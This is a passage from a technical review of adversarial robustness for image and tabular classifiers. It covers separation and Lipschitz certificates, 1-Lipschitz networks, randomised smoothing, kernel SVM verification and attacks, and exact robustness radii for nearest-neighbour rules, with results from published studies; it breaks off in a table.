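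This classifier resembles nearest neighbours but uses the distance to every input that a class could produce, not just to the training examples. To see whether the theorem might apply to real images, Yang and colleagues measured l-infinity distances in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes).

| Dataset | Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image | Usual perturbation size |
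|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual perturbation size, as the theorem requires. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this holds only after removing a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. Large distances might be a side effect of high dimension, since any two unrelated images differ a lot in at least one pixel. To check, Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random and found smaller separations than with the real labels.

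The theorem covers every image the distribution could produce, whereas the measurements used only finite samples. The measurements make a conflict between accuracy and robustness unlikely on these test sets, but they don't rule out rare pairs of similar images with different labels.

Yang and colleagues also found evidence that ordinary network architectures can represent such classifiers. They trained networks with access to the test images and reached at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. This doesn't show that training could find such a network without seeing the test set.

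### Local Lipschitz constants and robust accuracy

Normally trained networks fell far short of this. Yang and colleagues compared several training methods and estimated each network's local Lipschitz constant by searching around every test image for the steepest change in the scores. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for l-infinity perturbations of size 0.031. TRADES, Zhang, Xing and colleagues' 2019 training method, penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed copies.

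| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Estimated local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Penalty on gradients | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, penalty weight 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 |
| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

The most robust network had the smallest Lipschitz constant, and the least robust had by far the largest. But the gradient penalty and TRADES with weight 1 gave nearly equal constants, even though accuracy under attack was twice as high with TRADES. This is probably because robustness also depends on the gaps between scores, which the constant doesn't measure. On MNIST, raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 6 in a small network cut the constant from 9.69 to 2.87, yet accuracy under attack fell from 96.60% to 93.68%. These figures come from single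 training runs, and the attack took only ten steps, so the accuracies under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to poor generalisation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. For TRADES with weight 6, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and barely changed ordinary accuracy. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell slightly with dropout, to 43.07%.

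Additional training data has since helped much more than dropout did. According to Brau and colleagues, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is now 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. The study that reported this result predicts that accuracy will plateau near 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations.

### Which assumptions produce a conflict?

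Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that accuracy and robustness can be incompatible. In their example, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the first feature of an input is the true label, +1 or −1, flipped with a small probability. The other features are Gaussian, with mean m for one class and −m for the other. Each of these gives little information about the label, but together they can give more than the first feature does.

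Suppose the first feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 100 others with m = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the sum of these 100 weak features predicts the label with about 97.7% accuracy. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.4 can change their means from 0.2 to −0.2, which reduces that accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Using the weak features instead therefore adds less than three percentage points of accuracy and loses almost all the robustness.

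This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because the assumptions differ. Gaussian features are unbounded and the first feature is sometimes wrong, so the classes overlap and no positive separation exists. The adversary can also move each feature by at least 2m, the full distance between the class means, whereas the theorem limits movements to half the distance between the closest inputs of different classes. When classes overlap, robustness can unavoidably reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on how the inputs are distributed around the boundary. The separations in the image datasets suggest that these benchmarks, at the usual perturbation sizes, are closer to the theorem's conditions.

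Even so, separation does not make a robust classifier easy to learn. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct data in which every coordinate except the last is randomly +1 or −1. An unknown rule assigns a label to each combination of these coordinates, and the last coordinate is the label times a tiny number. Any two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one coordinate, so the classes are well separated and a perfectly robust classifier exists. A perfectly accurate classifier is also easy to find, because the sign of the last coordinate gives the label.

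But an adversary can set that coordinate to zero. The classifier must then apply the rule, and the training data contain no information about combinations that they don't include. A training set of 50,000 inputs with 23 coordinates covers at most about 1.2% of the combinations. No learning method achieves an average robust accuracy above 51% over all possible rules.

CIFAR-10 may have a milder form of this problem. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. Much of the information that helps ordinary classifiers is therefore also present in features small enough for an adversary to erase.

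### What 1-Lipschitz networks certify

Calculating a deep network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. For a linear layer and the l2 norm, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Ten layers that can each double a vector's length give a bound of 1,024, and the distance certified this way is usually far shorter than the true distance to the decision boundary.

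A 1-Lipschitz network keeps every layer's constant at 1 or below, for example by using matrices that rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. The whole network's constant is then at most 1, and the l2 certificate is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The standard network had a score gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 reached the boundary. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified distance of 0.24, which requires a score gap of only about 0.34.

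Training must still produce large enough gaps. A common approach uses a hinge loss that penalises even a correct prediction if its gap is below √2 ε, where ε is the distance to certify. The choice of loss has a large effect. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two losses. One gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy, and the other gave 61.7% certified robust accuracy for l2 perturbations of size 36/255 (about 0.14).

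As the signed-distance argument suggests, the Lipschitz constraint doesn't stop these networks from fitting the training data. Prach and Lampert trained one that classified almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly with a certificate of at least 1, but it did much worse on test images. Doubling the training data raised certified robust accuracy on test images by about 5 percentage points.

The norm matters when comparing these results with those of Yang and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an l2 certificate of 0.14 guarantees robustness only to l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.14/√3072, or about 0.0025. That is about a twelfth of the perturbation size in their experiments.

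*Randomised smoothing* gives a score with a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and predicts the label the network chooses most often. If the two most frequent labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the l2 certificate is (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)), where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the certificate is about 0.32. The probabilities are estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and each prediction usually takes thousands of evaluations of the network.

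*LipNeXt* (2026) scales 1-Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters. Transformers are a harder case because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A certificate can also be wrong because of an error in the program that computes it. The usual iterative method for finding a matrix's largest stretch factor approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified distance that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe flawed software that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on more images than should have been possible if the certificates were correct.

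## Are kernel SVMs robust in the input space?

A kernel SVM is a linear SVM in feature space, so training widens the margin between the classes there. But an adversary changes the input x, not the feature vector φ(x), and the margin in input space can be almost any size even when the margin in feature space is wide.

For example, suppose a hard-margin SVM with a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 0.01 is trained on one positive and one negative input on the number line. If the inputs are 0.1 apart, the kernel value between them is e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero, so their feature vectors are √2 apart. The feature vectors are still √2 apart if the inputs are 100 apart. The SVM has a feature-space margin of about 0.71 in both cases, but its boundary is midway between the inputs, so the input margin is 0.05 in the first case and 50 in the second.

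### Converting a feature-space margin into an input distance

To get a guarantee about inputs, we need to know how far the feature vector moves when the input moves. The score is f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, and the length of w is the RKHS norm ‖f‖. The offset cancels when we compare two scores, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |w·(φ(x) − φ(x′))| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

The score therefore changes by at most its RKHS norm times the distance moved in feature space. For a Gaussian kernel, K(x, x) = 1, and expanding the square of that distance gives

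‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′) = 2 − 2 exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/2σ²).

Since 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never more than t, the right-hand side is at most ‖x − x′‖₂²/σ². The feature vector therefore moves by at most the input distance divided by σ, and ‖f‖/σ is an upper bound on the score's Lipschitz constant. The general Lipschitz certificate then guarantees that

robustness radius at x ≥ σ |f(x)| / ‖f‖.

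With f(x) = 1, ‖f‖ = 5 and σ = 2, moving x by less than 0.4 in l2 distance cannot change its label. The certificate would fall to 0.04 if either σ were 0.2 or ‖f‖ were 50, with the other values unchanged.

Retraining with a different σ also changes the norm, as the table shows for two training inputs that have different labels and are a distance of 1 apart. The true robustness radius of each input is 0.5 in every row.

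| Kernel width σ | RKHS norm | Feature-space margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 4.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 20.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The narrowest kernel has the widest feature-space margin and the shortest certificate. With the widest kernel, the certificate is nearly exact.

With a narrow kernel, an SVM's certified radius shrinks as the training set grows. The training inputs' feature vectors are almost perpendicular, so giving all n inputs a functional margin of 1 requires a weight vector with a norm of about √n if the classes are the same size. For 10,000 training inputs, the certified radius at a training input is only about σ/100. The true radius need not shrink this way, because the SVM mostly gives an input the label of its nearest training input.

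If the offset is zero, the certificate also can't exceed σ, or about 1.18σ if we use the exact feature distance instead of the simpler bound, because every feature vector has length 1 and so |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖. For example, the score exp(−x²/2σ²) is positive everywhere, so no movement changes the label, yet the simpler bound certifies only a distance of σ at x = 0. A short certificate is therefore weak evidence that a kernel SVM is fragile.

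Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved a version of this conversion for any kernel that depends only on distance and decreases with it. *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) restates the result for K(x, x′) = g(‖x − x′‖), where an input movement of c moves the feature vector by at most √(2g(0) − 2g(c)). The formula gives a much smaller certificate for the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖₂/σ), because this kernel has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. A small movement c shifts the feature vector by about √(2c/σ), so f(x) = 1, ‖f‖ = 5 and σ = 2 give a certificate of only 0.04, a tenth of the Gaussian kernel's. But the two kernels define different norms, so this doesn't show that a trained Laplacian classifier is less robust.

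### Verifying the score around one input

Because the norm is a single number for the whole score function, a verifier can often certify more by examining the score near one input. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) does this with abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of computer programs. The verifier starts with the range of values the adversary could give each coordinate and carries these ranges through every step of the score's formula. The resulting range contains every score the adversary can reach, so the label is safe if the range excludes zero.

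For a linear SVM with two classes, the range is exact because each coordinate appears only once in w·x + b, so the adversary can set all coordinates to their worst values at the same time. A kernel score contains each coordinate once for every support vector, and simple interval arithmetic treats these appearances as unrelated. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although x − x is always zero. The terms of a kernel score have positive and negative weights and largely cancel each other, so these errors can become much larger than the score itself.

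Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the problem with a quadratic kernel and four support vectors. The input is (5, 1), and each coordinate may move by up to 1. The true scores range from about 0.9 to 2.3, so the positive label is safe, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −9.2 to 12.7. Their second method writes the first coordinate as 5 + ε₁, with ε₁ between −1 and 1, and uses the same ε₁ wherever that coordinate appears, so linear terms cancel correctly. Squares and exponentials don't fit this form, so the method approximates them and collects the approximation errors in one extra term. The resulting range, from 0.20 to 3.07, is entirely positive, which certifies the input. Neither method is always tighter, so their tool runs both and keeps the overlap of the two ranges.

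Verification also loses precision when there are more than two classes. SVM software commonly trains one classifier for each pair of classes and predicts the class that wins the most pairwise votes. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and two possible inputs. Class 1 wins three votes at both inputs. Class 5 wins two at each input, but a different two, so across both inputs it wins each of its four votes once. A verifier that records only the possible outcomes of each vote separately has to allow for class 5 winning all four, so it can't certify class 1, even if it analyses every pairwise classifier exactly.

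The method still worked well on MNIST. The table covers the first 100 test images and l-infinity perturbations, and compares SVMs with two neural networks that another verifier, DeepPoly, had analysed. Ranzato and Zanella read the network percentages off published charts.

| Classifier | Certified at 0.01 | Certified at 0.02 | Certified at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
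| SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 9 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Network with adversarial training | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| Network with ordinary training | 95% | 50% | 10% |

The SVM percentages leave out images the SVM misclassified. The comparison also depends on both the robustness of the classifiers and the precision of the verifiers, so the 10% for the ordinary network may partly reflect a loose analysis. The Gaussian SVM figures don't have this problem, because a certificate is a proof. A perturbation of 0.03 in every pixel has an l2 length of 0.84, so the norm-based certificate would have needed a radius of 0.84 to cover the same perturbations.

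Certification took at most half a second per image. The percentage of certified images fell as the training set grew, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. The fall could also reflect a weakness in the verifier, because more training data usually means more support vectors and more approximation error. Certification was also less successful on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) uses a different method, based on duality. The dual of a minimisation problem gives a lower bound on the minimum, which here is the lowest score the adversary can reach.

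### Early attacks and the effect of kernel width

Attacks on SVMs are older than these verifiers. Wu and colleagues mention work from 2004 and 2005 on spam filters, which found that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear SVM without making the email harder to read. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) introduced a gradient-based attack that also works on nonlinear classifiers. A 2014 follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, showed that an attacker who doesn't know the SVM's score function can still evade it reliably by training a substitute classifier on similar data and attacking that.

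For a Gaussian kernel, the gradient has a simple form:

∇f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) (xᵢ − x) / σ².

To lower a positive score, the attack moves the input towards nearby negative support vectors and away from positive ones. But if every support vector is at least 10σ away, every kernel value is at most e⁻⁵⁰ and the gradient is almost zero. The attack may then fail even though an allowed perturbation would change the label.

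According to Yadav and colleagues, Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found that carefully making the kernel less smooth made Gaussian SVMs much more robust to gradient attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, an MIT thesis by Wang (2021), concluded that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Both results can be true, because Gaussian SVMs with different kernel widths are very different classifiers, and a vanishing gradient could account for some of the apparent gain from a less smooth kernel.

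Yadav and colleagues tested the effect of kernel width using kernel ridge regression. With the Laplacian kernel, narrower kernels generally gave higher accuracy under strong attacks and sometimes lower accuracy without them. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect varied between datasets. The only attack they used in these tests was projected gradient descent, so vanishing gradients may have affected the results for narrow kernels.

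### How kernel machines compare with neural networks

The main experiments in Yadav and colleagues' 2026 preprint compare kernel classifiers with neural networks on five image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST with more test images), SVHN and CIFAR-10. Each kernel classifier uses a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel and either the hinge loss of an SVM, the squared loss of ridge regression or the logistic loss. The networks are a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a much larger one (WideResNet).

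Each type of model used the settings that gave the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation images. The comparison is therefore between classifiers that someone might deploy without thinking about attacks. It doesn't show how robust each type could be if tuned for robustness.

They attacked each model with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and with a version from AutoAttack that adapts its step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. The table gives some results for l-infinity perturbations, as percentages of test images.

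| Model | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| SVM, Gaussian | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| SVM, Laplacian | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Logistic loss, Laplacian | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

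On Fashion-MNIST, the Laplacian SVM was about as accurate as LeNet without an attack and 42 percentage points more accurate under attack at 8/255. This fits Yadav and colleagues' summary that kernel machines gained up to 40 points in tasks with many classes and up to 70 points in tasks with two. The largest difference they describe is between Gaussian kernel logistic regression and the fully connected network when telling T-shirts from bags under perturbations of 20/255.

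Yadav and colleagues' KMNIST results don't fully support their conclusion that kernel machines are consistently more robust than normally trained networks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, both convolutional networks beat both SVMs. At 20/255, the Laplacian SVM was three points ahead of LeNet, and the Gaussian SVM was eight points behind. On CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat the fully connected network by at most 4 points in four of the five class pairs tested, and LeNet beat the kernel machines under l-infinity attacks.

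Results on tabular data were also mixed. On a dataset of census records, the fully connected network had 64% accuracy under the weakest attack, compared with 51% for kernel ridge regression. On a dataset of phishing websites, ordinary kernel ridge regression was less robust than the network at two of three perturbation sizes. A variant that learns which input directions the kernel should emphasise was more robust than the network at all three.

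The Laplacian kernel did better than the Gaussian in many of these tests, although the norm-based formula certifies a much smaller radius for it at the same norm and width. The formula therefore can't explain the experimental results, and Yadav and colleagues have no theorem that does. They suggest that kernel machines may have flatter loss surfaces, which give an attack smaller gradients to follow.

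### Could the attacks be missing something?

A flat loss surface could also make attacks fail on inputs that are close to the boundary, so Yadav and colleagues repeated many of their tests with an attack that doesn't use exact gradients. This attack estimates the slope from differences in loss between pairs of nearby inputs in random directions. For the kernel machines in the table above, it succeeded less often than projected gradient descent, so they found no sign of gradient masking.

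The random-direction attack did expose gradient masking in a related classifier, which approximates the Laplacian kernel with a finite number of random features. On KMNIST, with perturbations of up to 8/255, this classifier's accuracy was 84.6% under projected gradient descent but only 30.1% under the random-direction attack. For the full kernel machines, the attacks give only upper bounds on the robustness radius, and their designers tuned them for neural networks.

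Yadav and colleagues also compared robustness one image at a time. They took 388 Fashion-MNIST test images that every model classified correctly and used binary search to find the smallest perturbation size at which an attack succeeded. They then divided this distance for kernel logistic regression by the distance for each other model. For the median image, the ratio was above 1 even against adversarially trained networks, which suggests that the advantage isn't limited to a few unusual images. But both distances are upper bounds, so the true ratio could be below 1 if the attack overestimates the distance more for kernel machines than for networks.

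Kernel machines compare best with adversarially trained networks at large perturbation sizes. On KMNIST at 40/255, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy without adversarial training, compared with 28.0% for a LeNet and 20.1% for a fully connected network, both adversarially trained. However, those networks had trained against perturbations of only 16/255. The training loss can also matter as much as the kernel, because an SVM with the same Gaussian kernel did worse than both networks. The preprint gives the SVM's accuracy at 40/255 as 16.2% in the text and 3.9% in a table.

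### Adversarial training with kernels

Finding the worst movement of an input is generally intractable for a kernel machine, so Wu and colleagues let the adversary move the feature vector instead, as Ribeiro and colleagues do for regression. If an input can move by ε, its feature vector stays within a ball of radius

ε′ = √(2 − 2 exp(−ε²/2σ²))

for a Gaussian kernel. Training then minimises the usual penalty on large weights plus the adversarial hinge loss of a linear SVM, applied in feature space:

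½ ‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε′‖w‖).

Wu and colleagues use one random training input and one random feature at each step to avoid computing the kernel for every pair of training inputs. They prove that, with a suitably decreasing step size, the expected squared error in the score after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t. They report that the classifier withstood several kinds of attack in their experiments and took about as long to train as it did without adversarial training.

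The ball also contains many vectors that don't correspond to any input, so this training can protect against movements that no adversary could make. The method fails for large perturbations. Every Gaussian feature vector has length 1, so w·φ(x) can raise a functional margin by at most ‖w‖. Once ε′ reaches 1, at ε ≈ 1.18σ, the penalty ε′‖w‖ is at least as large as any possible gain. The best solution is then w = 0, which gives every input the same label. A narrow kernel can therefore make this training useless even if the classes are far apart in the input space.

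Yadav and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of the score at each training input, which approximates the effect of small changes to the input. The solution is then a weighted sum of kernel values and the kernel's derivatives at the training inputs, because the training objective depends on the score's gradient as well as its value. With n training inputs in d dimensions, a two-class problem has n(d + 1) coefficients, or about 47 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Ten classes would need about 470 million, so they restrict the form of the solution, which reduces the number of coefficients to about 48 million but makes the problem non-convex.

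This method needs a kernel and a loss with smooth derivatives, so it was used for Gaussian kernel logistic regression and not for SVMs or Laplacian kernels. On KMNIST, the resulting classifier had 88.4% accuracy without an attack and 82.4% under an attack of size 20/255. The accuracy of LeNet with ordinary training fell from 95.5% to 57.6%. In the image-by-image comparison on Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained kernel machine was the most robust model but had the lowest accuracy without an attack. Training it for ten classes took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for adversarial training of LeNet.

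## How far must an input move to change a nearest-neighbour prediction?

A Gaussian SVM with a narrow kernel usually gives an input the label of its nearest training input. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule always does, and its geometry is simpler because it has no weights or kernel width. For a fixed training set, two distances are enough to certify a lower bound on the robustness radius, and solving a series of small optimisation problems gives the exact radius.

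### A certificate from two distances

Let d_same be the distance from an input x to the nearest training input with the predicted label, and d_other the distance to the nearest training input with any other label. The prediction cannot change within

(d_other − d_same) / 2

of x. The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Moving x by δ changes its distance to any training input by at most ‖δ‖. After the movement, some training input with the predicted label is at most d_same + ‖δ‖ away, and every training input with another label is at least d_other − ‖δ‖ away. If ‖δ‖ is less than half the difference, the nearest training input still has the predicted label.

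This is a Lipschitz certificate. Moving the input changes each distance by at most the length of the movement, so half the difference between the two distances is a 1-Lipschitz score. This agrees with the earlier result that 1-nearest neighbour extends the training labels with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant.

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, provided the adversary's limit uses the same distance as the classifier. If the classifier uses l2 and the adversary is limited in l-infinity, we have to divide the certificate by √d, as for 1-Lipschitz networks.

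### Voronoi cells and the shortest path out

The *Voronoi cell* of a training input is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training input. In l2, the points equally far from two training inputs form a flat surface halfway between them, called a bisector. Each cell is a polyhedron whose faces are pieces of bisectors. The decision boundary consists of the faces between cells with different labels. The robustness radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest cell with another label.

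For example, take an input at the origin, a training input of the predicted class at (0, 1) and one of the opposite class at (3, 0). The two distances are 1 and 3, so the certificate is 1. The exact radius is the distance from the origin to the bisector, the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 4, which is 8/(2√10), or about 1.265. The closest boundary point is (1.2, −0.4).

An attack that moves the input straight from the origin towards (3, 0) reaches the boundary at (1.333, 0), so its perturbation is about 5% longer than necessary. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and the bisector is perpendicular to the line from (0, 1) to (3, 0), not to the line from the origin to (3, 0). Moving slightly downwards helps because it takes the input away from (0, 1). Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work assumed the shortest perturbation always lies on a straight line to a training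 input of another class, and that distances estimated this way can be wrong by an arbitrarily large factor.

The same calculation works for any pair of training inputs. If xᵢ has the predicted label and xⱼ has another, and xᵢ is the closer of the two to x, the distance from x to their bisector is

(‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖²) / (2 ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

To reach the cell of xⱼ, the input x must cross the bisectors between xⱼ and every training input with the predicted label. The distance from x to the farthest of these bisectors is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the cell, and the smallest of these lower bounds over all xⱼ is a certificate. This certificate is never worse than the simple one, because ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ is at most the sum of the distances from x to xⱼ and xᵢ.

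In the table, the input stays at the origin and the training input of the opposite class stays at (3, 0), while the training inputs of the predicted class vary.

| Predicted-class training inputs | Simple certificate | Bisector certificate | Exact radius | Straight walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.265 | 1.265 | 1.333 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1 | 1.265 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| (2.9, 0.7) | 0.008 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.5 |

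With training inputs at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the bisector certificate is too small because the closest point on either bisector is still on the wrong side of the other. The input must move to the corner where the two bisectors meet. With a single training input at (2.9, 0.7), the straight walk is seven times too long and the simple certificate is more than eight times too short. Both are inaccurate when x is much further from the two training inputs than those inputs are from each other.

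### The exact radius for one neighbour

One could compute the whole Voronoi diagram and measure the distance to each cell, but the time this takes grows like n^(d/2) for n training inputs in d dimensions. For MNIST images the exponent would be 392. Wang and colleagues avoid the diagram by solving a separate problem for each training input xⱼ with another label:

minimise ½ ‖δ‖² subject to δ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) ≥ ½ (‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖²) for every xᵢ with the predicted label.

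Each constraint requires x + δ to be at least as close to xⱼ as to xᵢ. The problem leaves out the other training inputs with different labels, because if one of them is closer than xⱼ, the prediction has changed anyway. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a convex quadratic program and can be solved in polynomial time. The exact robustness radius is the length of the shortest δ over all xⱼ.

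MNIST has about 54,000 training images with a different label from any given test image, so solving a program for each would still be slow. The dual of each program can be used to skip most of them. Any non-negative weights on the constraints give a lower bound on the distance to the cell, and putting all the weight on one constraint gives the distance to one bisector. If that distance exceeds the length of a perturbation already found, no shorter perturbation can reach the cell. Suppose the first example also had an opposite training input at (0, −5). Its bisector with (0, 1) is 2 away from the origin, further than the 1.265 already found, so its program can be skipped.

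Wang and colleagues go through the cells in order of their training inputs' distance from x and check each against eight bisectors. On MNIST, this left an average of 2.53 programs to solve per image and took an average of 8.3 seconds per image. Without the ordering, the averages were 25.49 programs and 36.7 seconds.

In a typical program on MNIST, only about 50 of roughly 7,600 constraints had a non-zero weight. The closest point of a cell is therefore usually a corner where dozens of bisectors meet, and neither a straight walk nor a projection onto one bisector is likely to find it. Because so few weights are non-zero, a solver that starts with every weight at zero and adjusts one at a time was more than 60 times faster than standard solvers.

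If an approximate radius is enough, one can solve only some of the programs. On MNIST, solving only the one for the nearest differently labelled image gave an average perturbation of 1.530, compared with the exact 1.491. Solving ten matched the exact average to three decimal places. Moving the input in a straight line towards each of ten nearby images and keeping the shortest perturbation gave 1.755 and took almost three times as long as the exact method.

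For l-infinity perturbations, the programs become linear. Wang and colleagues used them to compute the exact robust error of a nearest-neighbour classifier on Fashion-MNIST when every pixel can change by up to 0.1. The robust error was 78.25%, compared with an ordinary error of 23.47%, so an exact calculation can also show that a classifier is not robust. A small convolutional network had an ordinary error of 9.36%, which attacks raised to 81.85%.

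### Why more neighbours make the problem harder

With k neighbours, the prediction depends on which k of the n training inputs are closest. Each set of k training inputs has its own region, made up of the points that are closer to every member of the set than to any of the other n − k training inputs. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) describes these regions as convex polyhedra, each with k(n − k) linear constraints. With 2,000 training inputs, there are 2,000 regions for k = 1, about 1.3 billion for k = 3 and about 265 trillion for k = 5, although many may be empty.

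Yang and colleagues' exact attack searches every region with a different prediction. Their approximate version takes the nearest training inputs with a different label, usually 50, and searches only the regions that contain them. With one neighbour, the approximate attack's average l-infinity perturbation was at most 0.003 longer than the exact attack's on each of nine datasets. With three neighbours, it found shorter perturbations than all three older attacks on every dataset. On MNIST ones and sevens, its average was 0.097, compared with 0.221 for the best older attack. The MNIST distances are measured in a space of 25 features computed from the pixels, so they aren't comparable with changes to the pixels.

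Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, instead use gradients of the distances to training inputs, because the prediction itself has no useful gradient. Their attack picks a few nearby training inputs from the correct class and a few from another class. It then follows the gradient of a loss to bring the input within a threshold distance of the second group and keep it beyond that distance from the first. As the input moves, the attack updates the threshold and the chosen training inputs. It also restarts from several training inputs of other classes.

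The comparison used MNIST threes and fives, with 1,000 training images per class and all 784 pixels. The distances are average l2 perturbations.

| k | Method | Distance | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact region search | 2.475 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Approximate region search | 2.475 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Sitawarin and Wagner's older gradient attack | 3.434 | 1 minute |
| 1 | Their 2020 gradient attack | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
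| 3 | Approximate region search | 2.986 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Their 2020 gradient attack | 2.967 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Approximate region search | 3.247 | 44 hours |
| 5 | Their 2020 gradient attack | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

For one neighbour, the gradient attack's perturbations are 11% longer than the exact minimum. For five neighbours, they are 5% shorter than those from the region search, which took over 500 times as long. This comparison has no exact figures for k = 3 or k = 5, so both methods may greatly overestimate the true radius there. The exact search took 30 hours, probably more because of its implementation than the difficulty of the problem. Wang and colleagues' specialised solver needed about three minutes for 100 images with the full MNIST training set.

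### Certificates for more neighbours

The simple certificate extends to larger k. With two labels and odd k, a label wins if it has at least m = (k + 1)/2 of the k nearest training inputs. The prediction is therefore the label whose m-th nearest training input is closer. Moving the input changes its distance to each label's m-th nearest training input by at most the length of the move, so half the difference between the two distances is again a certificate.

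Wang and colleagues extend the bisector certificate in a similar way. For k = 3, the prediction changes only if at least two of the three nearest training inputs have a different label, so at most one has the predicted label. Each of those two must therefore be closer to the moved input than all but at most one of the training inputs with the predicted label, which requires a movement at least as long as that input's second-largest bisector distance. Since two differently labelled inputs must satisfy this, the certificate is the second-smallest of these values over all differently labelled inputs. The general version uses the m-th largest and the m-th smallest, and computing it takes no longer for large k than for small k.

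On MNIST zeros and eights, however, the certificate and the best attack moved apart as k increased.

| k | Certificate | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
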